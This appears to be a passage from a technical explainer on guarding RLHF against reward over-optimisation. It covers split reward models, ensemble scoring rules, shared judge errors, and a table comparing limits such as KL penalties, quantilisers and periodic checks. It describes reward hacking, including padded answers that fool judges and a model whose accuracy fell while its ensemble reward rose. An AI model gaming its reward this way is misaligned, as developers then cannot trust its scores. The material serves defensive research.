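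A loop can over-fit its checks as well as its score, but not before the first failed check, provided the developer looks only at whether each check passes. Until then every result has been a pass, so the loop has made exactly the changes it would have made without checks. She can therefore use the same questions each time, and the error bound for a list of candidates fixed in advance applies. Once she reads the failed answers, adjusts the loop and starts again, that guarantee no longer holds, and she needs fresh questions or a method like the reusable holdout.

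*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a check that requires fewer resources. The developer splits the preference data in half, trains one reward model on each half, then tunes the language model against the first and tracks its score on the second. This can reveal that tuning has exploited quirks of the first reward model, but it won't reveal a fault in the labels themselves, such as a bias towards long answers, because both halves contain it.

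### Combining several scores

A developer could tune against both reward models instead of keeping the second for checks. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules for combining reward models' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three models each score an honest answer 0.70, and score a padded one 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30. The padded answer has the higher average, 0.73, but loses under the other two rules (if the multiple is 1). An answer that wrongly gets 0.95 from all three models wins under every rule.

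*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about averages in general. Averaging reduces errors specific to one judge but not errors that all judges share. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared, averaging five judges reduces the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50 per cent.

The paper reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models already differed before they were trained as reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps and gives a rate at which the benefit grows. The proof treats the reward models as draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. More draws bring the average closer to that distribution's mean, which differs from the goal if the runs are all wrong in the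 same direction.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using other models' judgements as the reward instead of the correct answers. An ensemble of judges gave a smoother reward than a single judge, but accuracy still improved at first and then declined as the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model had apparently found tricks that worked on all the judges. A periodic check against the correct answers would have caught the decline.

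Ensembles also take more computing resources to train or run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as several small scoring layers on one shared network, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. These versions may lose some of the benefit, since models that share most of their parameters probably share more of their faults. For best-of-n sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps a single reward model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before choosing the best answer. The penalty helps only to the extent that the estimated uncertainty is high for exactly those answers that the reward model overrates.

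### The limits compared

| Limit | What the developer must know | Protection for the goal | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | Cost of a round and value of a point | Only if harmful changes raise the score very little | Almost nothing to run, but some false stops |
| Fixed limit on rounds or capacity | A level that comes before the peak | Good if the level is right, none if it is too high | Improvement given up |
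| KL penalty | That the starting model is acceptable, and how strong to make the penalty | Keeps typical behaviour close to the original, with no fixed cap on rare exploits | Running the starting model alongside |
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution and its average hidden cost | Expected cost at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's | A lower score than maximising would give |
| Worst-case objective | An upper limit on the angle θ | Best guaranteed true reward of any policy | Good policies rejected, and behaviour that is hard to measure |
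| Periodic checks | How to measure the goal directly | Detects falls larger than the noise, after they happen | Many human judgements |
| Score ensemble | Several scores with different faults | Against faults that the scores don't share | Training or running several models |
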